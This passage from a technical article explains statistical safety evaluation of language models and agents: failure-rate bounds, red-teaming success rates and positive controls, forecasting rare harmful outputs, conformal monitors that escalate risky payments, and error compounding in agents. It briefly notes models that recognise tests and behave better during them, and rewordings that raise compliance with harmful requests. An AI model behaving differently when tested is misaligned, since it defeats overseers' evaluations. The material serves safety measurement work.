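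Fixed prompts can be dependent too. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1+(m-1)r,$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $r$ is the correlation between results within a family. With $m=25$ and $r=0.1$, the divisor is $1+24\times0.1=3.4$. A test of 3,000 prompts then counts as about 880, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from 0.1% to 0.34%.

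Kaur warns that this effective sample size is only a rough guide, because the formula describes the variance of an average, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each family have its own failure rate. For 120 families of 25 prompts with the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 0.20%. Using the effective sample size correctly loosens the bound to account for correlation, but in this case it loosens the bound too much.

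The unit also matters when a test does find failures. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. By Kaur's calculation, this puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. Users receive replies, so a claim about deployment requires the rate per reply.

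### Attack success and positive controls

Red-teamers often report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce harm. To judge whether an attack's failure against a new model is informative, we also need to know how often the same attack would "succeed" against an acceptably safe model, even if a high success rate makes the attack seem like a demanding test.

Let $q_1$ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then multiplies the odds on "dangerous" by

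$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

In Kaur's illustrative figures, a failed campaign with $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$ cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark that compares rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. If $q_0$ is 0.85 instead, perhaps because a careless grader counts harmless replies as successes, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third, and five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign. If $q_0$ is also 0.9, a failed campaign provides no evidence, even though the attack success rate against dangerous models is the same in all three cases.

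To estimate $q_1$, testers need a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability or flaw. The office agent's developer could train a version that pays fake invoices under pressure and see how many independent campaigns expose it. If most don't, finding nothing in the real agent means little. The control also has to resemble the target, because if the real model recognises the test and behaves better during it, the control's $q_1$ will be too high. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Estimating $q_0$ is harder, but testers can safely use an upper limit, since a larger $q_0$ only weakens the evidence.

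### Benchmark prompts and ordinary traffic

None of this connects the test prompts to the prompts users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from the public LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset. On a measure based on shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. A measure based on neural sentence representations gave almost the same averages, 0.19 and 0.055. By other measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

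The comparison shows that these benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but it doesn't show that they misrepresent attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary conversations. A set of harmful requests could differ greatly from those conversations and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to test whether the benchmarks do. Text similarity also doesn't give a developer the likelihood ratio or total variation distance needed to extend a bound to deployment.

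Williams and colleagues' study of replayed conversations gives more direct evidence that prompts chosen for difficulty predict ordinary use badly. They also tested OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in deployment changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replaying a representative sample of conversations predicted it 92% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as replay. The sample also left out business accounts, API traffic and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the results are least informative about agents.

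### Forecasting failures beyond the sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. A language model chooses its output partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may still comply on the thousandth attempt. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. When two queries both produce refusals in a test, one can have an elicitation probability of one in a billion and the other, a near miss, can have a probability of one in 50.

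The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. The score rises with $p$ and spreads out probabilities that are all very close to zero.
2. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score estimates the level that about one query in 1,000 exceeds, the tenth highest the level that one in 100 exceeds, and so on. These levels are the *extreme quantiles*.
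3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, the line is $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$.
4. Extend the line. For a deployment of $N$ queries, set $S=1/N$ and solve for the score, $\psi_N=-(\ln N+b)/a$, then convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a large class of distributions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and $\ln S$ is then approximately linear in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this form for their scores, but they don't prove it.

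Suppose the office agent's developer scores 1,000 emails that try to make it forward confidential files. On the fitted line, one email in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.4%. Between these two points, the score rises from −2.22 to −1.71. If it rises by the same amount with each further tenfold drop in frequency, one email in 10,000 will work more than 3.7% of the time, and one in 100,000 more than about 14%. Yet if the developer had tried each of the 1,000 test emails once, the agent would probably have resisted them all.

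This forecast concerns what Jones and colleagues call the *worst-query risk*, the risk from the single most dangerous query. The chance of at least one failure anywhere in deployment can be much higher. A thousand queries with an elicitation probability of 0.1% each give a 63% chance of at least one harmful output. The researchers also forecast this aggregate risk by combining the extended line for the riskiest queries with the measured probabilities for the rest.

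### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The researchers divided these into small test sets and larger "deployment" sets, and forecast the worst-query risk in the larger sets for four Claude models. To reduce computation, they usually measured the probability that a model would output one specific harmful sentence. This is a proxy for the risk, since other sentences could convey the same information.

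When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures for all settings cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. However, many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute difference between the forecast and the true value was under two percentage points.

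The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. That is still a high rate, because underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it when making a safety decision. The forecasts also have no confidence level, so a developer can't use one as an upper bound as they could a Clopper–Pearson limit. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on the single-sentence shortcut.

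Jones and colleagues state that their forecast requires test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution, and attackers not to adapt their queries to the model's replies. Their experiments met both conditions by design, since the same prompt generated every query and nobody revised a query after seeing a reply. The reported accuracy therefore applies to extrapolation to more queries of the same kind, up to a thousand times as many, and doesn't show how accurate the forecast would be if the kind of query changed. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people may use a new model in new ways.

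### What later work improves

Research in 2026 has improved the measurements, found a weakness in the extrapolation, and produced firmer bounds for single prompts. It partly addresses the problem of test queries differing from deployment queries, but does not address attackers who adapt.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found the weakness by applying the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic. It scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

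Their analysis separates three sources of error. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. If the tail of the scores curves instead of following a straight line, the error can go either way. If the test contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of input, the forecast is too low, because the line describes only the other inputs. This can happen even when the test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one.

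A real change of distribution is worse for forecasts of the worst case, even when it is too small to have much effect on a bound on the average failure rate. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be very close by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. Suppose one deployment query in 10,000 is of a new kind that always causes a failure. The total variation distance is about 0.0001, so the average failure rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points. But a million queries will include about 100 of the new kind, and the worst-query risk is 100%.

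They propose retraining the model until the forecast fits it. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut it 3.2-fold. The method also worked when the test prompts came only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from other kinds, but the training needed samples of those other kinds. It therefore relaxes the first condition only for developers who already have some deployment data or a good substitute.

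*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) improves the first step of the forecast, measuring the risk of each query. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's chance of giving *any* harmful reply, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The correction works because they can compute every reply's probability under both models. Nobody can compute the corresponding probabilities for test queries and future user queries, so the same method can't correct for the difference between them. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely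 have.

Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each harmful request. For one request, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. A test set that covers the right topics in unrepresentative wording could therefore be badly misleading. Their predictions of the worst case among unseen queries were accurate, but they had divided one pool of rewordings at random into test and deployment sets, so the same-distribution condition again held by construction.

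*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model shows rare behaviours, without access to its weights. It uses a small language model to define a distribution of artificial prompts, then searches in stages for prompts that produce worse and worse behaviour. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rare behaviour was a response of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). One prompt in ten led to more than 878 tokens. Of those, one in ten led to more than 1,719, and of those, one in ten led to more than 8,118. Of that last group, 33.5% reached 20,000. Multiplying these shares gives an estimate of $0.1^3\times0.335$, or about 0.03% of prompts.

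That probability depends on the artificial prompts as much as on the model. When the researchers used a different small model to generate the prompts, one Nvidia model's estimated rate of overlong replies fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces an estimator for much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and a better way of scoring estimators against known answers. The scoring rule can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, and it still works when an estimate is exactly zero. On small models, the ranking of the methods changed with the penalty, and a method that tends to overestimate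 did best when underestimates were penalised more heavily. The inputs still come from a distribution that the researcher specifies in advance.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* gives a proven lower bound, rather than an estimate, on the probability that a model replies harmfully to a single prompt. Its algorithm explores the tree of possible replies token by token, starting with the branches most likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, because the replies it leaves out could only add to it. For one dangerous request to a small Llama model, about 1,000 generated tokens were enough to prove that the probability of harm was at least $6\times10^{-7}$. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful reply and gave an interval from zero to 4.9%.

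A positive lower bound proves that harm is possible, so it can refute a claim of perfect safety, but it can't show that harm is rare. The method still relies on Clopper–Pearson for an upper limit. Each bound concerns one fixed prompt, so it needs no assumption about which prompts users will send, but it also doesn't measure how often they will send that one. The researchers leave distributions of prompts to future work.

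To cover attackers who adapt, a developer would have to score whole conversations or campaigns instead of single queries. Angell and colleagues sketch such an extension, in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies. The estimated probability of harm would then account for the model's influence on what the user says next. The estimate would hold in deployment only if real users and attackers responded to the model as the simulated user does.

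## Conformal prediction and its dependence on exchangeability

*Conformal prediction* changes a model's output, unlike a failure-rate bound, which leaves the system as it is. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability, called the *coverage*. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method starting in the late 1990s. It suits systems that should hand over to a person when they are unsure, because a set with several answers is a natural signal to stop and ask.

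### The split conformal procedure

Suppose the office agent uses a classifier to sort each incoming request into one of four types: routine, confidential, needing approval, or fraudulent. The developer wants a set of types that includes the right one at least 90% of the time. In *split* conformal prediction, the developer trains the classifier on one body of data and keeps separate *calibration data*, here 99 requests of known type. The developer then takes these steps:

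1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to that type.
2. Compute the score of the true type for each of the 99 calibration requests.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For each new request, output every type whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.82, the set includes every type that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.18. For a request with probabilities of 0.70 for routine, 0.25 for needing approval, 0.04 for fraudulent and 0.01 for confidential, the set is {routine, needing approval}, and the agent asks before acting.

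With $n$ calibration scores and an error target $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer. With an error target of 0.1%, the sets can therefore exclude answers only if there are at least 999 calibration cases.

### The rank proof

The prediction set contains the new request's true type if that type's score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If the new score and the calibration scores are all different, this happens exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest of the 100, because at most 89 calibration scores are then below it.

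If the 100 requests are exchangeable, so are their scores, and the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. So

$$P(\text{the set contains the true type})=\frac{90}{100}.$$

Ties can only raise the probability of coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ in general, and at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$ when there are no ties.

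The proof requires only that the new score is equally likely to have any rank. It doesn't need independent requests, normally distributed scores or an accurate classifier. A poor classifier produces large sets, but they still contain the true type 90% of the time.

The developer must choose the score without using the calibration requests. A classifier trained on those 99 requests would usually fit them better than it fits new ones, so their scores would be too low and the threshold too strict. In the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the exact condition is that the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable given the training data.

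The ranks also stay equally likely if colleagues change how they word their requests because an agent will read them, as long as the change affects all 100 requests alike.

### What the 90% averages over

The 90% is an average over both the cases that might arrive and the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. It does not guarantee 90% for each kind of case or for the threshold the developer actually has, though people often read it that way.

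Suppose one request in ten concerns a payment, and the prediction sets contain the true type for 50% of payment requests and 94.4% of the others. Average coverage is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 94.4% ≈ 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the agent misreads half of the requests that could cost money.

The developer can fix this by calibrating payment requests separately. Ten of the 99 calibration cases are payment requests, so their threshold is the highest of those ten scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that separate thresholds give the promised coverage within each group, provided that the developer defines the groups without looking at the calibration data. The developer can also group cases by their true answer, for example to get 90% coverage for fraudulent requests. Either way, each group needs at least nine calibration cases of its own, because with fewer its threshold would be infinite.

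Coverage guarantees can't usefully be extended to every individual input. If inputs vary continuously, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage at every input, for every distribution, would have to include any given answer, however absurd, in its prediction set at least 90% of the time. This is because no finite sample can rule out a rare, isolated input with a completely unexpected answer.

The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a developer normally draws one set and uses its threshold for every deployment case. For i.i.d. cases without tied scores, the coverage of a threshold computed from 99 calibration scores follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Under this distribution, 95% of calibration sets give coverage between about 83% and 95%, and about 46% give less than 90%.

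A developer who wants 95% confidence that the particular threshold they compute gives at least 90% coverage can use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which leaves about a 2.5% chance of falling short. This guarantee is of the same kind as a Clopper–Pearson limit and requires a stronger assumption than the rank proof. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive it for i.i.d. cases and explain that exchangeability isn't enough, because the quantiles of the calibration scores might then not approach the true quantiles even in a large sample.

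### Conformal risk control and the decision to escalate

Missing the true answer is not always the harm that matters. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method from coverage to expected loss. Let $\lambda$ measure how cautious the system is, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration case $i$, which never exceeds some limit $B$. The developer picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

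$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next case is at most $\alpha$. When the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this guarantee reduces to that of split conformal prediction.

Suppose a monitor gives each of the office agent's proposed payments a risk score, and any payment scoring above a cut-off goes to an employee for review. The loss is 1 if a harmful payment goes through without review and 0 otherwise. With 999 past proposals of known outcome and a target of 1%, the condition allows at most nine unreviewed harmful payments, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%. The developer chooses the highest cut-off that meets this condition. The probability that the next proposal is harmful and goes through without review is then at most 1%.

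*CORA* (2026) builds a gate of this kind for agents that operate a phone. Low-risk taps and swipes go ahead automatically. Riskier ones go to a second component, which explains the risk and makes the agent reconsider, abort or ask the user to confirm.

The method also requires *monotonicity*, meaning that more caution never increases the loss on any case. In the proof, a hypothetical developer who can also see the new case's loss chooses $\lambda$ so that all $n+1$ losses average at most $\alpha$. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. The real developer can't see the new loss and substitutes the worst value, $B$, which gives a setting at least as cautious. Monotonicity ensures that this doesn't increase the loss, so the bound still holds. Without monotonicity, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$,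 whatever the target.

An employer might care about the share of harmful payments among those that go through unreviewed, but this target breaks this condition. Suppose a cut-off lets through 100 payments, two of them harmful, and a stricter one lets through 40 of these, one of them harmful. The stricter cut-off raises the harmful share from 2% to 2.5%. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) targets this kind of rate, the share of errors among the answers that a model gives rather than withholds. The payment gate's 1% does little to limit the harmful share of payments that go through unreviewed. If only a tenth of proposals go through unreviewed, up to 10% of those could be harmful.

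If a loss sometimes rises as caution increases, a developer can replace it at each level of caution with the largest value it takes at that level or any higher one. This restores the guarantee, but may make the gate needlessly strict unless the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps. Monotone losses make the chosen setting stable when one case is left out, and that stability controls the risk. Other stable procedures can therefore qualify for a guarantee too.

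Many gates have no such guarantee. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) picks its threshold on a validation sample and reports the accuracy of the accepted answers, but states that it offers no finite-sample bound on their error rate.

### How much coverage a small drift can cost

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of the guarantee remains when exchangeability fails. In its method, the developer gives each calibration case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with higher weights for cases expected to resemble the new one. The new case gets weight 1, and because its score is unknown, the procedure treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the lowest score for which the cases scoring at or below it hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. If all weights equal 1, this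 is the ordinary conformal procedure.

Write $Z$ for the whole sequence of cases, including the new one, and $Z^i$ for the same sequence after case $i$ and the new case have swapped places. Let $R(Z)$ be the list of scores computed from $Z$. Then

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,\mathrm{TV}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{w_1+\dots+w_n+1}.$$

The sum is the *coverage gap*. Each term measures the effect of one swap, and every term is zero when the cases are exchangeable. If the cases are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case, which is easier to reason about.

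Take the 99 calibration requests in order of arrival, and suppose that they are independent but drift, so that a request $j$ places before the new one differs from it by a total variation distance of at most $0.001j$. With equal weights, the gap is at most

$$\frac{2\times0.001\times(1+2+\dots+99)}{100}=0.099.$$

The guarantee falls from 90% to 80.1%. If each case instead has 0.95 times the weight of the case after it, the gap is at most 0.037 and the guarantee is 86.3%.

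With these weights, the 99 requests carry about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones. Faster decay soon makes the sets useless. At a decay factor of 0.9, the new case takes slightly over 10% of the total weight, so the calibration scores can never reach a 90% share and every set contains all four types.

Weights also help with sudden changes. If an update completely changed the requests 20 cases ago, the factor of 0.95 gives a limit on the gap that is still as high as 36 percentage points, but after 60 cases the limit is under 5 points.

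The bound compares scores instead of whole requests, which can make it much tighter. For example, a change in the senders' email addresses could make the requests very different while leaving the classifier's scores unchanged. Data drift can also raise coverage, as it does when requests become easier to classify.

This gap is a problem for safety work because it is subtracted from the guaranteed coverage. Losing 3.7 points may be tolerable with an error target of 10%. But a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration cases, and with 999 equally weighted cases the same drift makes the formula's gap 99.9 points, which reduces the guaranteed coverage to zero. Giving older cases less weight can't restore the guarantee unless even older cases are added. Without them, the new case's share of the total weight would rise above 0.1% and the threshold would become infinite.

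Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar result for expected losses in *Conformal Risk Control*, but their bound adds up the distances instead of averaging them. With 99 cases, this drift would add 4.95 to the bound on a loss that can't exceed 1. The payment gate avoids this problem because its loss is always 0 or 1, so the gate amounts to split conformal prediction and the averaged bound applies.

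The calibration data don't reveal these distances, so Barber and colleagues recommend the method where there is prior reason to expect a small gap, such as gradual drift. They acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage for a case that bears no resemblance to the calibration data.

### Weights for a known change in the inputs

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. In this case, the developer can recover the full 90% if they know how the inputs have changed.

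Suppose colleagues notice that the agent pays invoices quickly and send it more of them, so payments grow from 10% of requests to 60%. With 50% coverage for payments and 94.4% for other requests, overall coverage falls to 68%. This happens because the developer calibrated on the old mix, and calibrating on requests collected after the change would prevent it.

Tibshirani and colleagues show how to keep using the old calibration data. Let $w(x)$ be the likelihood ratio for input $x$, deployment over calibration. It is 6 for payment requests (60%/10%) and 4/9 for the others (40%/90%). For a new input $x$, each calibration score gets the weight

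$$p_i=\frac{w(X_i)}{w(X_1)+\dots+w(X_n)+w(x)},$$

and the remaining weight goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new one. The threshold is again the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%. This works because, if someone revealed the 100 cases but not which of them was new, each would be the new one with probability proportional to its likelihood ratio. Under exchangeability all those probabilities were 1/100.

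With ten payment requests among the 99 calibration cases, the weighted data carry about as much information as 26 equally weighted cases. For a new payment request, the infinite score gets 5.7% of the weight, so the sets can still exclude some types. If only one of the 99 had been a payment request, that share would be 10.8% and the set would contain every type. The procedure thus becomes uninformative, rather than wrong, when the calibration data contain too few examples of a kind of request that has become common. But no weighting can account for a kind of request that had zero probability in calibration.

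Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a 90% coverage target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases but only 82.2% of cases from a deliberately shifted test set. Weighting by the true likelihood ratio raised coverage on the shifted set to 90.8%. Coverage was 91.0% when they instead estimated the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from shifted ones, which requires deployment inputs but not their outcomes. However, the inputs had only five features, and one of the two classifiers they used could represent the artificial shift exactly. Estimating the ratio for free-text requests would be much harder.

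Separate thresholds for payments and other requests would have handled this change without a likelihood ratio, since 90% coverage in each group gives 90% in any mixture of them. The weighted method needs less data in each group, but it guarantees only average coverage over one particular new mix, so payment requests could still have lower coverage than the rest.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the weights also assume the deployment distribution was determined independently of the calibration data. Inputs chosen using those data need different weights. A developer who doesn't know the ratio but learns outcomes during deployment can instead keep adjusting the threshold as the outcomes arrive, which gives a different kind of guarantee.

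### What "distribution-free" leaves out

Papers on conformal prediction usually call its guarantee "distribution-free". *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), which uses the method to locate mistakes in the records of AI agents, uses that term and calls exchangeability "a mild assumption".

Conformal prediction is "distribution-free" in the sense that its rank proof works for any distribution of requests and scores. But the calibration cases and the new case must still come from the same distribution, and a safety claim relies on this assumption to link the calibration results to the new case.

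Barber and colleagues tested how the order of the data affects the coverage of conformal prediction. They predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states from 3,444 records covering two and a half years, using a version of the method that refits the model for each candidate answer. With a 90% target, coverage was 85.2%, and the shortfall came mostly in the middle of the period, when transfers were harder to predict. They then shuffled the same records into random order, which changed only how earlier records related to later ones, and coverage rose to 89.9%. On the original sequence, giving recent records more weight raised coverage to 89.0%.

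Whether exchangeability is a mild assumption depends on where the new cases come from. Researchers can guarantee it by randomly splitting one dataset into calibration and test cases. In one experiment in *Conformal Risk Control*, a medical image model with a 10% target missed an average of 9.87% of the polyp area over 1,000 such splits. The office agent's developer can't use this method because next month's requests don't exist yet when this month's calibration data is collected.

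## Agents whose actions determine their later inputs

From its second step on, the office agent's inputs depend on what it has already done. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found this dependence in 499 episodes in which coding agents looked for the files relevant to a software issue. The file paths that had just appeared in an agent's tool output were the best predictor of its next action, and those paths depended on its previous actions.

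### Independent episodes made of dependent steps

Such dependence leaves a guarantee about whole episodes intact as long as the episodes are independent of each other. To see what that requires, write episode $i$ as

$$\tau_i=F(x_i,\xi_i,\nu_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the opening task, $\xi_i$ is the randomness in the model's outputs, and $\nu_i$ is everything unpredictable about the people and tools that respond. $F$ stands for whatever stays fixed: the model's weights, its prompts, its tools and the mailbox it starts from. If the triples $(x_i,\xi_i,\nu_i)$ are i.i.d., so are the episodes, because applying one function separately to i.i.d. inputs gives i.i.d. results. The zero-failure bound and the conformal rank proof then both apply, with one episode as one case.

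*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact for a self-driving car and a pedestrian who reacts to it. The pedestrian's path depends on what the car does, but repeated runs of one fixed driving policy are still i.i.d. *Consilience* (2026), a method for steering discussions among language-model agents, likewise calibrates on complete discussions, keeping the controller, model and prompts fixed.

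The argument stops working in these situations:

- The agent carries memory from one episode into the next.
- The developer has a guarantee for single steps but needs one for episodes.
- The test inputs come from records of another agent's behaviour.

Memory changes $F$ from one episode to the next. Suppose the office agent keeps a log of past tasks and tends to copy its entries. It does harm in 0.1% of episodes while the log is clean, and in 5% once the log contains a harmful episode. Tests that clear the log before each episode would measure 0.1%. But if the deployed agent keeps its log for 1,000 episodes, the expected number of harmful ones is about 19 instead of 1.

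The 5% figure is invented, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks, failed attempts in a model's context lowered its performance by 10–20%. The models tended to make errors similar in structure to those in the failed attempts, and even successfully checking their own work didn't remove the effect.

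A developer with a small trial deployment can copy the logs of many separate users at random moments and start each test from a different copy. The tests are then independent, and they include the effects of memory during the trial, but not the effects of logs that have grown for another year.

### Fifty steps at a 0.1% error rate

Developers often measure errors per step, because one episode supplies many steps to count. Suppose the office agent's error rate is 0.1% per step and a task takes 50 steps. The *union bound* says that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

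$$P(\text{at least one error})\le\sum_{t=1}^{50}P(\text{error at step }t)\le50\times0.001=5\%.$$

This holds if the error rate at every step is at most 0.1% whatever has happened before, or, under a weaker condition, if the rate at each step is at most 0.1% when averaged over the agent's own episodes. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves a slightly tighter product bound when each step's guarantee holds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Here the product is $0.999^{50}=95.1\%$, so at most 4.9% of episodes contain an error.

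Now suppose that the 0.1% applies only until the first error. That error puts the agent in situations it can't handle, such as working from a file it has corrupted, and every later step fails. Step $t$ then goes wrong whenever the first error has occurred by step $t$, so the expected number of errors per episode is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1-0.999^t\right)\approx1.25.$$

With a constant 0.1% error rate, the expected number of errors per episode would have been 0.05. The share of episodes with no errors is still 95.1%, because the error rate before the first error is unchanged, but an average bad episode now contains about 26 errors instead of one. An employer who wants to limit the number of episodes that go wrong is therefore no worse off, but one who wants to limit the number of wrong payments has 25 times as many.

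Average error rates at each step describe this agent poorly. They rise from 0.1% at the first step to 4.9% at the last, and their sum is 125%, so the union bound gives no information. Multiplying the 50 average success rates gives an estimate that 28% of episodes are free of errors, but the true figure is 95%.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a simpler example of why such products fail. Two steps each succeed half the time, depending on the same coin toss. If both succeed on heads, the whole task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds. Multiplying the step rates gives 25% in both cases. The exact calculation multiplies different quantities,

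$$P(\text{no error in }T\text{ steps})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t),$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the probability of an error at step $t$ given that every earlier step succeeded. In ALFWorld, a simulated household in which agents act through text, Lin and colleagues found that errors clustered within episodes for both models they tested. Multiplying average step rates therefore made error-free runs look rarer than they were.

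Counting steps also provides no extra evidence about episodes. If 60 test episodes of 50 steps are all clean, the developer has 3,000 clean steps and might claim an error rate below 0.1% per step. Over 50 steps, that amounts to 4.9% per episode, the same limit that 60 clean episodes support. The developer might also apply the per-step rate to tasks of 500 steps, although the test provided no information about what happens after step 50.

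### Error rates from another agent's path

A per-step rate often comes from recorded work. The developer shows the agent the situations that a skilled employee met, one at a time, and counts how often the agent would have acted differently from the employee. Because the situations are recorded, the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own choices.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for agents trained to imitate an expert. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the result is

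$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the agent's policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. $\epsilon$ is the rate at which the agent disagrees with the expert in situations the expert reached.

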